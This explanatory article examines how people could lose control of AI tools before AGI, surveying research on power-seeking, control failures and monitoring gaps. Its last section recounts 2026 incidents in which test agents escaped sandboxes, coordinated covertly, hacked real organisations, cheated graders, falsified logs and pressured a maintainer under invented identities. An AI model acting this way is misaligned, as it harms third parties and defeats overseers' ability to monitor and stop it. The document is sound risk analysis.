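# Losing control of AI tools before artificial general intelligence is built

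## What is the scenario, and who has described it?

People might lose control of an AI system that falls well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The system would be strong at a few tasks and weak at many others, and the damage might end AI development before AGI arrives. Much of the discussion of AI catastrophe instead concerns what might happen after AGI is built.

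In this scenario, losing control of AI tools causes a disaster that destroys the AI industry before it can build artificial general intelligence. This differs from the better-known intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI systems accelerate progress until machines far surpass people.

### Three claims

In this scenario, an AI tool gets beyond control, the result halts AI development, and this happens before AGI exists. All three claims must hold, and evidence for one does little to support the others. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about long routes to catastrophe in general: every step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument.

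An AI failure is a contained accident if people keep control. In 2025, an AI coding system wiped a working service's entire live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that regaining control was simple.

If AI development resumes after the event, the scenario is a catastrophe followed by a recovery. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes such a case as one way AGI might be delayed. In its scenario, narrow AI makes viruses easier to manipulate, and one person releases an engineered pandemic far worse than COVID-19. Millions die, world trade shuts down, and a depression lasts a decade. AGI is delayed past 2042, but nothing in the scenario rules it out permanently.

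If AGI comes first, people lose control to AGI itself. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes an AI slightly above human level that has escaped onto the internet. It has little time, and it stages a global catastrophe to stop other teams from building rivals. People lose control and no longer develop AI, but the system responsible is already general.

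### What the words mean

An AI tool is an AI system below general intelligence that people build or use for a limited range of tasks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, uses the term "Tool AI" more strictly, for systems under guaranteed human control. That definition rules out losing control of a tool. Whether the scenario could happen should depend on the facts rather than on a definition, and Aguirre does not use his definition to dismiss it. He points out that a chainsaw is also a tool, and when he asks whether people can manage powerful tools short of AGI, he answers "a clear...maybe".

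The word "tool" also suggests something that stays idle until somebody uses it, which is no longer true of many AI tools. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The same model can answer questions as a passive assistant and then work as an agent once its user connects it to a browser, a payment account or a company's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise during 2025 in the number of deployed agents, along with a rise in their autonomy. Unlike earlier generative models, according to the paper, agents act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to.

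None of this requires general intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that a self-driving car has a main goal (to get from A to B), subgoals that change along the route, and a model of the road that includes the effects of its own driving. More recently, the policy analyst Dean Ball warned in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) of agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

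AGI is the hardest of the terms to define, and the claim that control is lost before AGI is built depends on the definition. Aguirre distinguishes three grades. Weak AGI performs a broad range of tasks at the level of an average person. Partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level without help, a standard that no individual human meets. He placed leading models of early 2025 in the weak grade. If weak AGI is enough, AGI already exists and no future accident can come before it. If only full AGI counts, the scenario remains possible as long as AI systems have some serious gap in their abilities, and people still dispute whether today's systems have one. Aguirre also mentions a reported clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that defined AGI by revenue rather than ability,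 as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

Some related scenarios fall on the border between tool disasters and AGI disasters. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a disaster caused by systems slightly above human level "in relevant domains". These systems can do new scientific work but cannot rapidly improve themselves. Which kind of disaster this is depends on how many domains are relevant.

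Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for a system cannot correct, restrict or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. Stix and colleagues compared official definitions and found some looser than this and others stricter. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers the deleted database. The International AI Safety Report, a multinational scientific review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes it. The definition used here also excludes the database, because the harm was far below the scale at issue, but it does not require the loss of control to be permanent, since a system could do serious harm even if people regained control of it after a week.

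Control in this sense is relative. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it through a gap, G(t) = A(t) − C(t), where A is what AI systems can do at time t that matters in the world, and C is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula can't be computed and serves only as shorthand. It still shows why a modest system can be a serious problem, because A is large when a limited system runs at great scale or makes consequential decisions, and C may be small for reasons unrelated to the system's intelligence.

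Misuse is the deliberate use of a tool to cause harm, as in the engineered pandemic above. It can turn into loss of control when a weapon escapes its user's control, so the two are not always easy to separate. The standard example, from Turchin and Denkenberger, is an AI-driven computer virus that somebody builds to cripple an enemy's infrastructure and that later strikes the whole world, perhaps by accident.

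A delay is an interruption of days to years, after which progress resumes. A halt is an end to progress towards AGI that lasts for decades or for good. A depression of ten years falls close to the border, and there is no natural place to draw it more sharply. The distinction matters because a disaster can be enormous and still produce only a delay. It can also work the other way. Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity and by persistence, and they sort them into three degrees:

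- deviation, which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

They place the lower edge of the bounded class at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, adapting a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks on data. They define persistence as how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which leaves out the work of standing the fallen ones up again. But whether there is a halt depends on that recovery work. Engineers might shut a runaway system down within days and then find that nobody can rebuild the chip factories, or that no government will let them try. So a bounded loss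 of control could produce a halt without anything close to extinction.

A voluntary halt to AI development would meet political resistance. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios. If governments keep to that position, development would halt only if the means of building AI were destroyed or a shock were large enough to change the minds of several governments at once.

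### Where the parts come from

The idea that people could lose control of a limited machine is as old as AI research. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made.

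The argument depends on speed. Over a limited range of operations, machines act far faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people at a task without exceeding human intelligence in any way. Their operators may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they send back no information about where his limbs are. In a commercial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

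Wiener's evidence was weaker than his argument. He cited draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, though they remained clumsy in the endgame. He took this to mean that they had escaped the fully effective control of their makers. The programs had become unpredictable, but anyone could have switched them off, and leaving them running would have done no serious harm. His argument about speed does not depend on the draughts example, and it supports the claim that a tool can get beyond control. Wiener offered nothing on halting AI development. His closest example was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch weapons. He thought that if the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

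Turchin and Denkenberger added the order of events. They objected that public debate clustered around two extremes, mild harms such as unemployment and human extinction caused by a superintelligence, and they set out to map the risks in between. They classified catastrophes by the power of the AI, which they expected to grow with time, and by whose agency causes the catastrophe, because that shows where to aim prevention. The table below condenses their classification.

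| Stage of AI | Catastrophes that start with people | Catastrophes that start with the AI's errors or aims | Catastrophes from many actors, or from none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: excels in particular domains, does not improve itself | Accident in critical infrastructure; terrorists using AI in biotechnology; wrong command to a robot army | Ransomware that pays people to improve it | Mass unemployment; an economy that runs without people; a super-addictive drug |
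| Young: around or slightly above human level, starting to improve itself | None listed | AI kills people to gain power, or stages a disaster to escape | Robots replace people |
| Mature: superintelligent and in command of the Earth or more | None listed | AI turns everything into paperclips, or breaks down | Cold war between two AIs |

The scenario belongs in the top row, which covers the narrow stage. Turchin and Denkenberger's full table has twelve entries at this stage. Six start with human error, malice or risk-taking, and five come from many actors or from none. Only the ransomware starts with the AI itself. It holds cryptocurrency and spends it on hiring people to install it elsewhere and add to its abilities, and it resembles the self-funding agents that Ball now warns about. The classification therefore gives good support to the claim that AI could cause a global catastrophe before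 AGI, but less to the claim that a tool would do so against the wishes of the people running it.

Turchin and Denkenberger address a halt to AI research only by implication. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, either of which would stop the research, and they do not ask whether a smaller disaster could stop it. (Their phrase "AI halting" refers instead to a superintelligence that breaks down or finishes its task.) They expected the risk to peak after the narrow stage, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs reach global power. In their view, a narrow AI virus confined to one domain, such as cars or power stations, would not cause extinction. That would take many viruses at once, or a single one designed for maximum damage and able to reach almost every computer. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies might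 keep up, and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

Later writers have mostly strengthened the case that control can fail early. A 2022 proposal was to call the danger "uncontrollable AI" instead of "AGI", since a system might defeat attempts to correct it without matching people at everything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AIs need only a few specific capabilities to cause a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) still sorts risks by stage, arguing that the catastrophic risks of AI could materialise at different points in its development, including long after AGI.

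Some people who take narrow AI seriously disagree with this scenario. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide harms will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, and gives bioweapons, large cyberattacks and dirty bombs as examples. But it names loss of control as a risk that does "rely on the existence of AGI". If that is right, tools short of AGI threaten us mainly through misuse, and the scenario cannot begin. The article gives no reason for the restriction, and Wiener's argument from speed counts against it, because a machine that finishes before its operators understand what it is doing has escaped their control, however little else it can do.

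## How can a system get beyond control without general intelligence?

In the argument for saying "uncontrollable AI" instead of AGI, control is like a game. A system has a plan for reaching a goal, but the people responsible for it don't want the plan's results, so they try to correct its decisions, restrict its actions or switch it off. If the system gets around nearly all of these measures and reaches its goal, it has won and people have lost control of it. Whether this can happen before AGI depends on how broad a system's abilities must be for it to win.

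### Control as a contest

Computer programs beat the best human players at chess and Go although they can do little else. A contest over control is much more complicated than a board game, but the same principle may apply. A system needs only enough skill to beat the people it faces in its particular situation. It must model the relevant part of the world, make a plan, act on it by operating machines or influencing people, measure the results and adjust. An ability to manipulate people would help a great deal. Handling tools or moving around a room might hardly matter, even though a machine that can't do these things falls short of human ability.

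The argument also depends on what the system's model of the world contains. A chess program plans well but doesn't account for its own off switch, because its model covers only the board. A system whose model includes itself can account for the fact that it won't reach its goal once it is off. If it does, it will tend to treat staying on as a step towards the goal, whatever the goal is. Similar reasoning favours keeping the goal unchanged and getting more computing power. None of this requires consciousness, a fear of death or self-improvement, although a system that had got beyond control might improve itself later.

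Board games are an imperfect comparison for a contest over control. Go has two players and fixed rules, whereas people who are losing control of a system can call for help, change the rules or cut the power. A Go program also learns from millions of practice games, and no system can practise escaping from real human institutions on that scale. Game-playing programs show that a system can be highly skilled without being general, but they don't show whether a narrow skill would be enough against people who can change the rules.

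Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states more exactly what a dangerous system would need. He sets three conditions:

- advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy or persuasion;
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world;
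- strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Carlsmith says that the capability condition does not require AGI. A system has to excel at some powerful tasks, not all tasks, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. He accepts that this is a low bar and that some systems that clear it might pose little threat. Strategic awareness is the harder condition for a limited system to meet. By Carlsmith's test, a system has it if it could work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses the answers in its planning. He judged that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go world champion, and self-driving cars could plan but lacked strategic awareness.

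Systems have come closer to meeting these conditions since he wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, models have shown more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that current systems use limited forms of these abilities in some scenarios.

### Enough power for a catastrophe

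Carlsmith's argument has six steps and ends with an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. At one step, AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do a total of more than $1 trillion of damage. At a later step, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone. A disaster could end AI development without reaching that later step.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls this lesser degree of power a "major strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier term, "decisive strategic advantage", describes enough power for an AI to achieve complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with a catastrophe defined as serious damage to human well-being across the world and ten million or more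 deaths. An AI with this advantage could devastate the world without being able to rule it, or even to survive the devastation.

Sotala calls the abilities that would give a system such an advantage "crucial capabilities", and his main examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good the system must be at them depends on the defences it meets, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which a system becomes dangerous. A powerful position can also make up for limited ability. Sotala notes that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

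Sotala also explains why a weak system might act against people before it is sure to win. If several such systems exist, each risks being overtaken by a stronger rival, so a poor chance now may be better than a worse chance later. In one of his example scenarios, various systems reason this way, escape and do catastrophic damage before people regain control.

He wrote mostly about AGI, however, including a "dumb" AGI with only the abilities needed for a takeover. In the abstract of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter behind his post, Sotala writes that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. In another of his scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another to narrow systems. But upgrades make some of those systems general before they make all the decisions, so AGI arrives before the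 final loss of control. Of the two scenarios, only the one with premature attacks could take place entirely before AGI, and it still requires systems that can reason about their rivals.

### Losing control without an opponent

People can lose control of a system that doesn't plan around its operators, though Carlsmith thinks systems that do are by far the most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to stop it, so it is hard to see why they would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem in time. He compares such harm to nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but is not trying to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the danger he has in mind because they replicate, but they also lack the relevant kind of intelligence.

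This is a good reason to doubt that a mindless tool would cause human extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller catastrophes, because people may already have given the tool a lot of power. Stix and colleagues look at where people deploy a system, what it could affect from there and what it is allowed to do, because they think researchers still understand too little about dangerous abilities and tendencies. They also count "pure malfunctions", failures that have nothing to do with the system's goals, as a possible trigger for loss of control. These might happen even if developers learned how to give AI the right goals. Stix and colleagues are writing about highly advanced future systems, but a malfunction does not require advanced intelligence.

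Noticing, containing and correcting a problem also take time. Control fails when

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) > t(harm),

where the terms on the left are the times people need to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out, and t(harm) is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, build this condition into their definition. They study AI agents that work inside the companies that develop them. Control is lost, on their account, when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code and infrastructure within the time needed to prevent serious harm.

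An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. A company uses an AI tool to delete duplicate files from its servers. After an update, the tool starts to treat the only copies of customer records as duplicates. It deletes them from the servers and then from the backups, and after 40 minutes the company can no longer restore them. A monitoring program reports every 30 minutes. An engineer then needs 15 minutes to understand the report and get permission to stop the tool, and another 5 minutes to cut off its access. If the fault begins just after a report, the response takes 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 minutes, which is too long. If it begins just before one, the response takes about 20 minutes and the company can still restore its records. The company fails to stop the tool in time whenever the fault begins more than 20 minutes before the next report, which happens one time in three.

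Suppose a new version of the tool works twice as fast but is no more intelligent. The company now has 20 minutes instead of 40, and the engineer needs all 20 even if the report arrives at once, so more frequent monitoring no longer helps. The company could still keep a backup that the tool can't reach, or install a cut-off that automatically stops the tool when it deletes too many files in a minute. Fast tools can therefore be controlled in principle, but people have to foresee the kind of fault that will occur and prepare these defences in advance.

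A system can get beyond control by acting faster than its controller can react. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a controller who is too slow to react has to act on predictions instead, and that people may be bad at predicting a complex AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat reaction time as a capacity that a controller can lack, just as a heater can lack power. If a thermostat runs only once a day, the room gets cold however good the heater is. A controller can also be overwhelmed by numbers. A missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once. Making a person approve every action could prevent this, but it slows the system to human speed and removes much of the reason for using it.

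An AI system is harder to shut down once it has been widely copied. An operator can switch off a system that runs in one data centre, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Deleting 99.9% of ten thousand copies would still leave ten. Theft can have a similar result. Carlucci and colleagues observe that when a model is stolen, the company loses intellectual property, but society may face uncontrolled proliferation. *The Singapore Consensus* adds that people might release highly agentic systems on purpose. But a copy does nothing until somebody runs it, so copying leads to a catastrophe only if people misuse the copies or the software spreads by itself faster than defenders remove it.

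Dependence on a system slows the decision to shut it down. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know they should take a system offline but don't. A company may need the revenue, or an essential service may no longer work without the system. Powerful investors may resist, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. Suppose that shutting the system down would cause a loss of D, that the feared accident would cause a loss of H, and that the operators put the accident's probability at p. If a shutdown would prevent the accident, it reduces expected losses only when p × H is greater than D. D rises as people come to rely on the system, so the operators need stronger evidence of danger before they act, and they lose time waiting for it.

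A system can become hard to overrule even if it has no formal power. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so no one is willing to switch it off even though they could.

Operators who misunderstand a system are slower to detect problems with it. Barrett and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Operators may underestimate a system's abilities and give it safeguards designed for something weaker. They may overestimate its abilities and rely on it for work that it can't do. Or conditions may change after testing, so that the system behaves in new ways while operators still trust the old results. Overestimation matters most for systems without general intelligence, because it makes their limitations dangerous. Chin and colleagues cite Uber's self-driving test car, which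 killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.

### When every part works

Barrett and colleagues and Carlucci and colleagues borrow their methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both groups use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which models an organisation and its machines as control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives information back. Analysts ask what would happen if the controller failed to give a command, gave it unnecessarily, gave it at the wrong moment or kept it up for the wrong length of time. The process can leave its safe limits even when every part does what its designers intended, so older kinds of safety analysis, which look for a broken part, can miss the danger.

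Chin and colleagues give a harmless example. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set a book's price automatically, each in response to the other's price. Together the programs raised the price to more than $23 million. Neither program was remotely intelligent, and neither had malfunctioned.

Carlucci and colleagues applied three such methods to an imaginary AI company, whose safeguards they reconstructed from the published policies of real ones. They found that the documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but say much less about who is in charge of them. The documents mention an authority to pause or restrict AI systems without naming anyone who holds it. They name someone who can expand the use of a system, but nobody who can reduce it. Monitoring has a 30-minute delay, which the researchers compare with how fast a coding agent acts. They add that companies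 may have filled these gaps internally, and that other analysts might draw the control loops differently. The study therefore identifies places where control could fail, but does not show that it has failed anywhere.

Safeguards also weaken over time. Barrett and colleagues describe how organisations relax after a period without accidents, which they take as proof that their precautions were unnecessary when they may only have been lucky. Several weaknesses can build up this way until one event exposes them together. Organisations are then tempted to fix whatever set off the accident without changing how they work.

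None of this gives a probability of disaster. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating one by breaking the path to disaster into steps, as analysts do for cyberattacks, but concluded that it could not be done. There is no agreed list of steps, tests of how systems tend to behave are still immature, and no such catastrophe has happened.

### What the newer definitions require

Experts used to treat loss of control mainly as a threshold, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting it from public information. In this view, people either controlled a sufficiently capable system or did not, and losing control put humanity's survival at stake. Newer work recognizes degrees of loss of control. But when Stix and colleagues compared definitions, they found that some researchers still tie the term to systems more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence. Others, including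 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, require only that the machine be sufficiently capable.

Two prominent definitions of loss of control changed between 2025 and 2026 in ways that bear on whether it could happen before AGI. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, as Stix and colleagues quote it, referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". The 2026 edition leaves out "such as AGI". The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* drops the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and requires instead that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so a disaster can now count even if people recover from it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between costly and impossible recovery, because responders can still regain control in the first case.

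These changes make it easier to ask whether a tool could cause such a disaster, though they don't answer the question. The *International AI Safety Report* still limits the term to general-purpose systems. That includes a model that writes code and answers questions, whether or not it amounts to AGI, but excludes a system specialised for one job.

Chin and colleagues go furthest, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any. For example, a court that receives more fake AI-generated evidence than it can examine has lost some control of its work. The definition also implies that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time.

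A definition this broad makes the claim too easy to prove. A broken thermostat counts as a loss of control, and so does an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. Chin and colleagues respond that one should always ask who has lost control, and at what level. A delivery company can lose a truck and still deliver the goods. For AI tools to end AI development, governments and large institutions would have to lose control of things that a modern economy can't do without. Small failures are weak evidence that this could happen.

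Researchers have described large-scale losses of control that stop short of extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight included engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, a large war and a cybersecurity incident. The estimated damage across all 12 ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. These scenarios are hypothetical, and how many there are is not evidence of how likely they are. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly.

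### Would the winner already be general?

One possible reason for Transformer's view that loss of control relies on AGI is that people who want to stop a system will look for whatever it does badly. If it is very good at hacking but very bad at persuasion, they can disconnect it and it won't be able to talk them out of it. If it can persuade people but can't earn money, they can stop paying for its computers. To keep winning, the system must have no weakness its opponents can exploit, and such a system is close to what people mean by AGI.

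The argument is persuasive if the contest is long. Over months, governments could bring in experts, cut off power and supplies, pass emergency laws and try one method after another. A system that withstood all of this would need a wide range of skills and the ability to learn new ones. It would probably count as at least partial AGI on Aguirre's scale, so the example would be a disaster caused by AGI, or by something so close that the difference hardly matters.

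Wiener's argument from speed applies to short contests. A system that does irreversible harm within an hour needs to be good at only one thing, because its opponents have no time to search for its weaknesses. Such systems are possible because AI capabilities can be uneven. A system might outperform every human expert at finding software flaws but be unable to run a small business, so few people would call it an AGI.

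People can also lose control of a system that has no strategy at all, if they depend on it too much to switch it off or misunderstand what it is doing. Barrett and colleagues compare this with control in large organisations. A chief executive is less capable than thousands of employees put together, yet directs them through a hierarchy of instructions and reports. If a good structure lets the less capable side keep control, a bad structure might let a system escape even when it is much less capable than its operators.

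Transformer's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is probably right about systems that would have to resist determined opponents for a long time. Without AGI, the harm has to happen quickly, or the people in charge have to leave the system running. Both conditions also limit the damage. A fast failure may destroy everything within its reach without becoming a global catastrophe. If the harm is slow, people have repeated chances to reconsider leaving the system running.

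## Have AI systems already acted beyond their developers' control?

AI systems have already acted beyond their developers' control, in one case for weeks, though they did limited damage. In July and August 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations without permission. All the agents were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to hack into practice targets. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

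### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents worked in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another.

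On 12 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note on an internal software service asking other agents for a missing file, according to the company's technical report on the incident. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this happening. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service as a message board. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

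On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it failed. Staff then found that somebody or something had gained administrator access to it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

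Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The company locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

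OpenAI discovered the problem on 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity on the company's own systems. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and they later gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff began to stop the test at 17:37. The next day they connected the activity with the break-in at Hugging Face. This was 12 days after the agents had regained internet access and 23 days after the alert that staff had decided did not require a stop. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. By 23 July it had shut down what it believed to be all work involving the main model and closely related models, but on 29 July it found one more version in use.

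In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI to reconstruct what the agents were trying to do. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

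Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. Within hours they had worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and its test would have accepted the answers the agents already had.

Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain false entries. The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning showed that these were meant to fool the grader rather than people. More careful falsification would have been harder to find.

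When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It later named four causes. One was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. The other three were that the agents persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and took on goals from one another. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and called the incident a "warning shot".

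### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and identified the three cases the next day. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so the earliest intrusion had gone undetected for about three months.

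Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests.

In four of the runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

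Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

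The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and stopped without being told to.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to break out to reach it.

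The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

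On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, though the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistence at a hard task, which a faulty prompt made harder in some runs. It also blamed its own choices in leaving internet access open, having no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and not telling the agents to leave real people alone. It still doesn't know how far the agents' behaviour reflected a belief that the exercise was fictional.

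### Faulty tests or unauthorised behaviour?

Some experts think the testers' decisions explain these events. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human choices that made the incidents possible, and she worries more about people who equip agents to cause harm deliberately. In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own cases, describing them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

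Good evidence suggests that impossible tasks drove much of the cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked computer infrastructure during the same test and found that the safeguards and instructions in its ordinary products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100.

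Others put more weight on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes. He says developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still can't.

The OpenAI case is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Many of them also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal of finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the message board during the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

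AISI's results suggest that the choice of model matters too. Under broadly similar conditions, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, against one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. Faulty prompts can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

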